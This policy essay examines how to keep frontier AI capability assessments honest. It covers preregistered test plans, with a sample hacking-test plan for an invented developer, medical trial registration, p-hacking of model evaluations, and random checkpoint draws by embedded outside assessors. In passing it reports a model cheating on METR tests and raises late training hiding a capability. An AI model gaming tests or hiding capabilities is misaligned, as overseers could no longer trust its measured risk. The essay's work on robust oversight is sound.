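Congress may reconsider the scope of assessment. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic sponsor was reworking it in November to add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build new models. The administration has continued with voluntary measures. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies that signed a separate White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety. This commitment doesn't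 apply to companies that haven't signed, however capable their models are.

Lawmakers could still use compute and revenue in a wider scheme. They could set a low compute threshold to exempt models too small to be dangerous, and use the automated tests to decide which of the others need a full assessment. Revenue could then determine who pays. A start-up with a powerful model and no sales would face the same tests as OpenAI, but a public testing centre could run them at its own expense.

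## Assessment plans fixed in advance

Calder already knew the score when it decided how to count Wren's four refusals, so it could tell which method would suit it. Deciding a month earlier would have prevented this. Under a pre-committed assessment plan, Calder records its choices for the whole assessment before anyone has results, and files a dated copy with someone who can hold it to the plan, such as the AI Office. After the tests, it sends the results and a list of every departure from the plan, with reasons.

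Researchers call it preregistration when a developer fixes its assessment plan in advance. The developer can still change the plan, but readers can see that it did and ask whether it had seen the scores first.

A plan can also commit a developer to a bad test. If Calder plans to test a weak checkpoint with a small token budget, it can follow the plan exactly and still get a misleadingly low score. Whoever holds the plan therefore needs the right to send it back before testing starts.

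### A sample plan for a hacking test

Suppose a standard prescribes 40 hacking tasks, plus a reserve list, for testing Wren's successor. In METR's example framework, a model reaches one hacking threshold when it can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The invented plan below uses that threshold.

| What Calder commits to | Choice it closes |
|---|---|
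| **Checkpoint.** Test the newest helpful-only checkpoint that exists at noon on 3 May. Repeat the tasks on the release candidate, with its refusals removed. The higher score counts. | Testing a weaker version than the one on sale |
| **Dates.** Start on 3 May and test for 20 business days. Deliver all results at least 10 business days before launch. | Rushing the tests, or reporting too late for anyone to act |
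| **Scaffold.** Use the common harness and the one Calder sells to customers. The higher score counts. | Using software that holds the model back |
| **Attempts and budget.** Make five attempts at each task, with 50 million tokens each. If the score is over 2 points higher than at 25 million, repeat at 100 million. | Changing the number of tries, or stopping while the score is still rising |
| **Scoring.** Report the share of attempts that succeed. Count refusals as successes. Rerun an attempt once if a tool breaks. | Deciding afterwards what counts as a failure |
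| **Comparison group.** Before 3 May, time five professional security testers on each task, without AI. Replace any task whose median time is outside six to ten hours. | Finding a more flattering human baseline |
| **Decision.** Below 34%, the model has not crossed the threshold. From 34% up, treat it as having crossed. If the score is under 50%, Calder may run 40 new tasks once, and may remove the extra safeguards if the combined score is below 39%. | Reading an unclear result as a pass |
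| **Retesting.** Run the 40 tasks on every later version. Repeat the whole plan if the score is 5 points above the reported one, or if the model gets a new tool that can reach a network. | Calling a new model an update |
| **Earlier trials.** List every run of these tasks on any version before filing. | Choosing the set-up after private practice |

The 34% and 39% limits follow from putting the burden of proof on Calder. With 40 tasks, 34% is roughly the highest score at which the usual 95% interval stays below 50%, and with 80 tasks it is roughly 39%. The optional second round gives Calder another chance to pass by luck. For a model whose true success rate is exactly 50%, it raises the chance of a wrong all-clear from about 2% to at most about 4%. If the plan allowed unlimited extra rounds, Calder could keep adding tasks until the score was low enough to pass.

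The comparison group takes the most work. If five people each spend about eight hours on each of 40 tasks, the total is about 1,600 hours, although other developers using the same tasks could share the results.

Calder will probably have to depart from the plan somewhere. Suppose that on the sixth day the testers find that a broken tool has spoiled seven tasks, and the one rerun of each that the plan allows doesn't fix the problem. Calder repairs the tool and runs the tasks again. Its deviation record should give the date, the change, the reason, whether anyone had already seen the scores, and the result with and without the change. If the two results are 25% and 28%, the AI Office needn't look further, but if they are 33% and 36%, it should examine the departure closely, because it changed the verdict.

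Records of changes to an assessment plan can get long. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how evaluation set-ups affect model rankings, logged 147 amendments to its own plan and recorded how the team had verified each one. The team also kept every negative result and redid four defective launches. This openness is admirable, but few readers will work through 147 entries, so a developer should first list the amendments that could change the verdict.

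### What registration achieved in medicine

Medicine has the longest experience with registered plans. Researchers running a clinical trial state in advance which outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year, so they can't later pick whichever outcome makes the drug look best. Laws in the United States and elsewhere require this.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked how well fixing plans in advance worked in medical trials. It compared the report of every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015, 67 in all, with the trial's earlier plan. All five journals endorsed guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and declare any changes.

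In 58 of the 67 trials, the report did not match the plan. Authors correctly reported 76% of the 97 registered primary outcomes, the ones that matter most, and 55% of the secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. They declared only about one new outcome in seven, although a declared change would have counted as correct reporting.

These figures don't show how often the switching made a treatment look better. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite covered eight studies of this question and found that switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

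Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* printed most of those it received, after an average delay of 150 days, while the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

The plans existed, often in public, and the journals had promised to enforce them, but hardly anyone was comparing them with the reports. Each comparison took between one and seven hours. Even if checking an AI assessment took ten times as long, it would still be little work compared with the testing itself. The checker also needs some power over the developer, because reporting a discrepancy doesn't change much if the recipient can ignore it, as an editor can ignore a letter.

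Some journals go further with registered reports, in which they review a study's plan and accept the study before its results exist, so a striking result cannot improve its chance of acceptance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) summarises early evidence that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than others. This could be because planning ahead reduces selective reporting, but researchers may also be more willing to register ideas they doubt, which would produce the same pattern.

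The AI Office could review plans before the tests, as a journal does for a registered report. It can't easily match the journal's promise to publish whatever the result, because nobody can promise Calder that it may launch without extra safeguards whatever its model scores. Calder therefore still has an incentive to depart from the plan, so the comparison at the end matters more than it does for a registered report.

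### How much developers must already fix

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to settle some of these matters in advance. Their frameworks must describe the trigger points for lighter tests, the risk tiers and the safeguards each tier would need. A developer must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before launching the model. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework.

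But the Code requires only a high-level description of the assessment process. A framework can satisfy it without specifying a checkpoint rule, a number of attempts or a comparison group, so Calder could comply and still leave most of the sample plan blank.

A developer can also rewrite its framework. Under the Code, it must add a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the new version to the AI Office. It must review the framework at least once a year and record any failure to follow it, with the reasons. This is a kind of deviation record, but the developer writes it about itself, possibly months after the launch. The Code's rules on frameworks don't specify which version applies to a model if the developer changes its framework partway through testing.

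Claude Mythos 5 would very likely have received the higher classification for novel weapons under the 2025 wording of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic judged it under a later version and did not give it that classification. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, and the timing doesn't show that it rewrote the rule to suit Mythos 5. But anyone who relied on the 2025 policy to predict how the company would treat such a model would have been wrong.

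A plan can prevent this by copying out the decision rule in full, as the sample does, instead of referring to "our framework". The version in force on the filing date would apply to that model. Calder could still adopt a stricter rule at any time, but if it wanted a looser one, it would have to report the verdict under both the old rule and the new one.

### Proposals for registering AI evaluations

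The most detailed proposal, *PREP-Eval* by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is a protocol that divides an evaluation into six phases. Evaluators file their goals, design and analysis plan at the end of the third phase, before they collect the data. At the end of the sixth, they file a report that explains every deviation from the plan. Two of the ten authors work at the AI Office, though that doesn't make the protocol official policy.

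The plan can be filed privately, which matters for dangerous capabilities. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post about setting up a registry, acknowledges that it could draw attention to hazardous research. Leaving that research out might not help, because a novice could learn something from the gaps. Filing a confidential copy with the AI Office avoids both problems, but the public then has to trust the office to compare the plan with the assessment.

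Few evaluators seem to preregister their plans. Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", though Gringras's own scaffolding study registered 29 analysis choices in advance and reported its deviations from the plan. Carro and colleagues note that AISI said in 2024 that it also used preregistration.

Reporting standards come closer to what developers already do. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should report which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, which findings would disprove their conclusions, whether they registered these in advance, and how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment. Developers can keep sensitive details out of the public report and show them to an independent body that vouches for them. But the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, and a developer can presumably meet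 the registration item by saying it registered nothing.

Without such details, outsiders could not compare a report with a plan. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) observes that developers almost never publish their red-team protocols or the reasoning behind their thresholds. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, found similar gaps in a much wider collection of about 100,000 results, mostly from ordinary benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric they examined, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. Their reporting format leaves pre-test commitments to separate registration systems, because evaluators rarely publish any trace of such commitments.

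### Plans that go out of date

AI methods change within months, so a plan may be obsolete by the time Calder carries it out. If a better scaffold appeared a week after Calder filed the plan, Calder would have to follow a rigid plan and report a score that everyone knows is too low.

Each plan covers a single assessment, so it needn't last for years as a law must. Calder would file it a few weeks before testing and write a new one for the next model. Calder can also plan for change. Vaccaro's template allows staged designs, in which researchers write down in advance how they will respond to different pilot results. For example, if a model gets more than 90% of the questions right, they will switch to harder ones from a reserve set. The sample plan's rule for doubling the token budget works the same way.

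If a change was not foreseen, Calder can run both the original plan and the improved version and report both results. This takes longer, but it shows how much the improvement added. If there isn't time for both, Calder must choose one, and the AI Office must judge its reasons without a second score for comparison. Registration also takes effort. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for compulsory registration in AI research, acknowledges that researchers report more stress and longer projects, although they recommend it overall. For Calder, a longer project could mean launching later or testing an older checkpoint.

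### Findings that nobody planned for

Some of the most important discoveries come from following up on something odd. For example, a tester who looked only at the planned scores would have recorded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests as success.

Vaccaro replies that a plan doesn't prohibit exploration. Researchers only have to label unplanned findings as such and, where it matters, confirm them in a new registered test. In ordinary science, an unplanned finding deserves less confidence until it is confirmed. For dangerous capabilities, it makes sense to treat findings of greater danger differently from findings of greater safety. If an unplanned test shows that Wren's successor can break into a well-protected network, Calder should add safeguards immediately. But Calder should have to confirm an unplanned analysis that suggests the model is safer than the planned score implied before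 removing any safeguards.

This rule will sometimes be too strict. Suppose testers discover that the answers to ten tasks had leaked into the training data, so the model scored too high. Calder would have to run ten new tasks before it could drop safeguards that it may not need. That delay is tolerable, since the new tasks might take only a few days. Making sure that testers explore beyond the plan at all is harder. Testers who have 20 days and a long list of promised runs may have no time left to investigate odd results, and a manager can say that the testers did everything the plan required. Calder could reserve a few days for open-ended work, but it can't specify in advance what the testers should notice.

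### Private trials before filing

The most serious objection is that Calder could try 20 set-ups in private, file the one with the lowest score as its plan, and then follow that plan exactly.

How easily a developer could quietly repeat a test depends on the test. Nobody can quietly run an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people 20 times, but automated hacking tests are much easier to repeat. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, five attempts at 40 tasks cost about $2,000. The economist John Horton and his colleagues concluded from such low costs that for experiments on AI models "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registration, as Vaccaro quotes them. Vaccaro concludes that low costs make registration more necessary. By choosing among 2,430 reasonable set-ups in a simulation, she could make language models appear to have a human-like bias towards numbers they had just seen,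 no such bias, or the opposite bias.

Her remedy is to require researchers to disclose their earlier trials, as the last line of the sample plan does. A developer can lie about these trials, but a false statement to a regulator is much more serious than a convenient choice of scaffold, and employees or computing logs could expose the lie.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a remedy that depends less on honesty. Researchers file their plan before the model they will test is released, so they can't practise on it. The team tested this on two questions with known answers: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none), and how often people ate less on the second of two days (about half the time). They tried 11 set-ups on a series of models. Whenever a set-up pushed the answer at least three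 percentage points in the wrong direction, they checked whether it did the same on the next model released.

| Test | False results | Disappeared on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| The team's own registered test, both questions | 7 | 6 (86%) |

When the team simulated a researcher who deliberately picked the most promising set-up, at least 60% of the false results still disappeared. The method detected real effects about as well as repeating the test on the same model. The median wait for a new model from any of four companies was 10.3 days.

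Luck may explain much of this success. The food diary test had only 100 items, so a model that guessed at random would reach the 53% mark about 31% of the time. If the models were guessing, 69% of the false results would have disappeared on the next try anyway, close to the 73% observed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that filing early stops researchers from exploiting luck, but weaker evidence that it stops them from exploiting a set-up that consistently distorts results.

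One such set-up is the harness that discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, which also lowered GPT-6 Astra's score two months later. A developer that had discovered this problem in private could have written the harness into the plan for its next model, expecting another low score. The sample plan makes this trick much harder by also requiring the developer's commercial harness.

Calder also has an advantage over the researchers in Thomas and colleagues' experiment, because it trains the next model itself. It could file its plan before training finishes, when the final checkpoint doesn't exist yet, but Calder would know roughly what that checkpoint will be like and could keep changing it. In the experiment, protection was still at least 50% when the researchers limited themselves to one company's models, although those figures rest on few cases. None of those companies was training its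 models with the researchers' plan in mind.

The AI Office could reduce this advantage by keeping some tasks secret until Calder has frozen the checkpoint. Calder could still practise on similar tasks, but it couldn't know its score on the secret ones. It would also still have written the rule for choosing which checkpoint to freeze, unless an outsider picked one at random.

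## Letting outside assessors choose what is tested

If an outsider chose the checkpoint, Calder would gain nothing by preparing a weak one for the test. In the simplest arrangement, Calder keeps a register of every checkpoint it saves, along with the files. An outside assessor decides which checkpoint to test and when. Calder's engineers load it onto a server, and the assessor runs the prescribed tasks on it. Under a registered plan, by contrast, Calder still chooses the checkpoint, but must do so before it knows the score.

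### What a few random draws can find

Suppose Calder has saved 50 checkpoints of Wren's successor, and ten of them would score above the threshold. By the pass@5 formula, five independent random draws have a 67% chance of including at least one of these high-scoring checkpoints, and ten draws have an 89% chance.

| Share of checkpoints above the threshold | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
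| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Neighbouring checkpoints are usually similar, but this doesn't change the figures because the draws are independent. Errors in the test do change them. If the test catches a checkpoint above the threshold only three times in four, the chance of success per draw falls from 20% to 15%, and the chance that at least one of five draws succeeds is 56%.

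The 5% row may be the most realistic. Models usually become more capable as training goes on, so perhaps only the last two or three checkpoints exceed the threshold, and five random draws would probably miss them. The assessor should therefore always test the release candidate and use the random draws to look for unexpected results in other checkpoints. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on hacking, which suggests that such results are possible.

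A high score from a checkpoint that Calder never releases still matters, because Calder's staff may be using that checkpoint and someone could steal it. The score doesn't prove that the released model is dangerous, but it is a good reason to test the release candidate again with more effort, in case late training only hid the capability.

### A register that leaves nothing out

Random draws work only if the register is complete. If Calder omits five of the ten checkpoints above the threshold, five of the remaining 45 exceed it, and five draws will include at least one of them only 45% of the time. If Calder omits all ten, the draws will never include one.

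An assessor can compare the register with the logs in which the training software records each save. Calder could also send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each file on the day it saves the file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The regulator could then confirm that the checkpoint under test is the one Calder saved in March, without holding the model. But hashes can't reveal a file that Calder never registered. Calder might leave a file out by honest mistake, because an engineer who trains a side branch from one checkpoint may think of it as an experiment rather than a version of the model.

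Calder must also keep the checkpoint files. If the model has a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, one checkpoint takes up two terabytes and 50 take up 100 terabytes, which is little for a company that can train such a model. Calder would still decide how often to save, so a rule would need to set a maximum gap between saves, such as 2% of the planned training.

Finally, the assessor needs access that Calder can't narrow. Picking checkpoint 37 achieves little if Calder supplies the model with its refusals intact, allows a tiny token budget, or has no free server until after the launch. The assessor may also need to fine-tune early checkpoints, because they follow instructions badly. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant any extra access an assessor requests unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should share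 with the assessor.

### Surprise visits and saved checkpoints

The timing of an assessment matters for anything that Calder could tidy up beforehand. Of the timing options that Charnock and colleagues discuss, assessments at the developer's discretion are the easiest to arrange, but a developer may be more willing to invite assessors when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule avoids this problem and gives the developer time to prepare. Assessments triggered by events, such as a jump in capability or a serious incident, use scarce assessors where they are most useful. But many of these events are visible only inside the company, so assessors depend on the developer to report them.

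If visits were unannounced, the developer would know only that one could happen within an agreed period. Inspectors already make surprise visits in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and British food hygiene. They would be awkward at an AI company because the developer may need time to vet people, prepare computers and arrange supervision.

A few surprise visits can also easily miss violations. If Calder breaks its own rules on internal use on 20 of the year's 250 working days, five visits on random days have a 34% chance of falling on at least one of those days, and 12 visits have a 63% chance. This supports Charnock and colleagues' preference for assessors who stay continuously, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, which each have at least two.

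Surprise matters less for checkpoints. An assessor who arrives on an announced date in June can ask for a checkpoint from March, and Calder can't weaken it without changing its hash. Preserving checkpoints therefore lets the assessor choose a date after the fact, and it costs much less than having someone in the building every day.

### Access, terms and publication

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to systems, staff and documents, and expect most assessments to need all three so that assessors can check one against another. To verify a register, an assessor would want the training logs, a conversation with the engineers who run the training, and Calder's own scores for each checkpoint. The paper proposes giving assessors the same access as employees who do similar risk work.

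The two sides would agree on terms beforehand, which could include company-issued computers, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and a promise not to sue assessors for good-faith testing within the agreed scope. But strict terms can defeat the purpose of letting assessors choose what to test. If Calder controls the assessor's notes or has someone escort the assessor everywhere, the assessor will find it harder to follow up on something odd.

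Publication can range from nothing to a detailed report, with a bare statement that a review took place or a summary in between. An exit clause that lets the developer block the findings might persuade more companies to take part, but the public could then learn little more than that the review happened. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could redact sensitive information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable, and assessors would state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. Even a short report could list which checkpoints the assessor requested and which the developer supplied, since dates and file numbers reveal very little.

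### The first assessors inside the companies

Charnock and colleagues report two embedded assessments from 2026. In March, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its system for monitoring AI agents. The exercise was a one-off, and a follow-up was only tentatively planned.

The other was the investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI first allowed two days on site, then two more visits, for a total of six days. The team had two people from METR and one from another nonprofit, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators could not query the model and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms.

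METR and Redwood also took part in a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes their access to code, documents and some technical staff as deep, though OpenAI had someone accompany them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The researchers couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

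These engagements show that outsiders can work inside a developer for a few weeks. The outsiders examined monitoring systems and an incident, but nobody drew checkpoints from a register for a dangerous capability test, so the engagements did not test the mechanism described here.

### Who chooses under current promises and laws

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to host an outside team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic expected the evaluators to watch models "take shape in training", which should let them see early checkpoints. But it was still working out many details and noted that there were no standards yet for what information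 evaluators should get.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge of "employee-like access". On 22 September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. It hopes access will let them "challenge our assumptions", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. But Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that under the principles, both sides agree in advance on the claims to assess, and access is proportionate and subject to legal, security and intellectual property limits. Because the developer must agree to the scope, it can exclude a checkpoint from the assessment.

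The actual agreements followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's terms, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, come closest to letting an assessor choose what is tested. The assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can sample "relevant checkpoints". But METR will look for misaligned behaviour, such as models working against their instructions, not skill with weapons or hacking.

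Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. Both receive "selected" models. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI listed tests of dangerous capabilities among its four priorities in September, but none of the four November projects centres on them.

Under the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, external auditors are to assess the six signatories' safety practices, NPR reported. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its November assessments as support for its commitments under the accord.

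Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues quote, will require large developers to retain a third party for annual audits from 2028. These audits cover compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, so the auditor would check whether Calder had followed the rules rather than test Wren. But the law also requires Calder's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If the framework promised that outsiders would pick the checkpoints, the auditor might be able to check whether Calder had kept that promise.

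| Arrangement | Who picks the checkpoint | Who picks the date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators (voluntary) | Not settled in the September announcement | Not settled, but Anthropic promised ongoing access |
| OpenAI's September principles (voluntary) | Both sides, through the agreed scope | Both sides, by agreement |
| METR at OpenAI | METR samples, within one agreed training run | Both sides, by agreement |
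| Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI supplies selected models | The assessors, within an agreed period |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No outside right to choose reported | No outside right to choose reported |
| Illinois audits (compulsory from 2028) | The developer, unless it has promised otherwise | Audits are yearly, but the requirement sets no dates for model tests |

Critics say OpenAI has retreated from Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors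 can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Limits on which staff assessors can talk to would matter a great deal for a register, because an engineer who knows about an unregistered branch might not be on the approved list.

### Security, cost and too few assessors

Developers worry that outsiders will leak secrets or take them to a rival. Testing a checkpoint exposes less than most embedded work, because the assessor can send the model questions without seeing its weights or training data. An unreleased model without safeguards is still dangerous in the wrong hands, so testing it on site makes sense. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the researchers used company devices that never left the building.

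Waiting periods can reduce the risk that assessors move to a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be free to join a rival immediately, so an assessor under strict restrictions could pose less of this risk than they do.

The cost depends on the test. Running AISI's short hacking tasks on ten checkpoints would cost about $35,500, based on the earlier estimate of $3,550 per run. The assessor can run the tests while training continues, so testing need not delay a launch. The assessor could use cheap automated tests to choose the checkpoint for a slow laboratory trial.

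The shortage of qualified people is a more serious problem. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra in five business days and got four, even after reducing the scope of its work. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, according to Mother Jones.

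Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity, which should help eventually. In the meantime, drawing checkpoints at random takes far less expertise than eliciting their capabilities. A small public office could draw the numbers and supervise while Calder's own staff ran the automated tests. Specialists would then need to examine only the checkpoints with surprising scores.

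### Assessors who depend on the developer

An assessor may choose easier tests if the developer is paying it. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, though it wants pooled or government funding in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* describes a separate partnership between the two companies to train 30,000 people on Claude, so a harsh report could cost Accenture more than its evaluation fee.

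On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter with minimum conditions for independence. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition.

Refusing payment doesn't make an assessor fully independent. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that getting free computing and access to unreleased models from them gives it a reason to stay on good terms. David Sacks has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI often gets to approve each member of its assessors'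 teams.

Assessors' dependence on developers to invite them back would be a bigger problem if they also chose which checkpoints to test. METR can attribute a bad result to the test if it runs a fixed test on the model it receives, but if it picks the one checkpoint that forces a delay, the developer may invite someone else next time. A regulator could remove much of this pressure by assigning the assessors itself and paying them from a levy on all developers, so that developers would have no say over who came back.

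### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Testing the right checkpoint does little good if the developer ignores the result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence of responses to outside evaluations. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard.

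The researchers checked whether each of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk had received a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. They found no such response for 154 of them (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% may include problems that companies fixed quietly, because a response counted only if the company documented it publicly and credited the evaluation. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the share they ignored would be 43%. Outsiders can't tell how many were fixed, which is itself a weakness. Even in the summer pilot, where OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

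Both sides therefore need to agree beforehand on what happens in response to results from assessor-chosen checkpoints. If Calder's registered plan requires extra safeguards whenever a late checkpoint scores above 55%, Calder can't hold off on adding them until someone complains. The same assessor could run a follow-up test to confirm that the safeguards are in place.

### Checking the assessor's choices

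The assessor, instead of Calder, would decide which checkpoints to test, how many, on what dates, and which odd results to pursue. An assessor who wants to be invited back could favour weak checkpoints, and one who wants attention could keep sampling until something looks alarming.

Suppose every checkpoint's true ability corresponds to a score of 50%, the threshold is 55%, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the assessor draws one checkpoint and tests it, the chance of a false alarm is about 5%. With ten draws, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 39%, but it falls to about 2% if the highest-scoring checkpoint must exceed 55% again on a retest. The assessor should therefore commit to the number of draws and the retest before starting, just as Calder has to commit to its plan.

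The assessor can draw checkpoints using a public random number. Calder numbers its 50 checkpoints from 0 to 49 and closes the register on Friday. The assessor has already promised to use a four-digit number from Saturday's national lottery, which is 4317. Dividing by 50 leaves a remainder of 17, so the assessor tests checkpoint 17. Neither side could have known the result when the register closed, and anyone with the list can repeat the calculation.

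Choosing tests purely at random would waste what an experienced assessor knows, for example that a new set of hacking exercises entered the training data in April. The assessor should be able to add a few tests of its choice, recording the reason for each before seeing any scores. A second assessor, appointed separately, could then repeat some of the tests and add one or two of its own.
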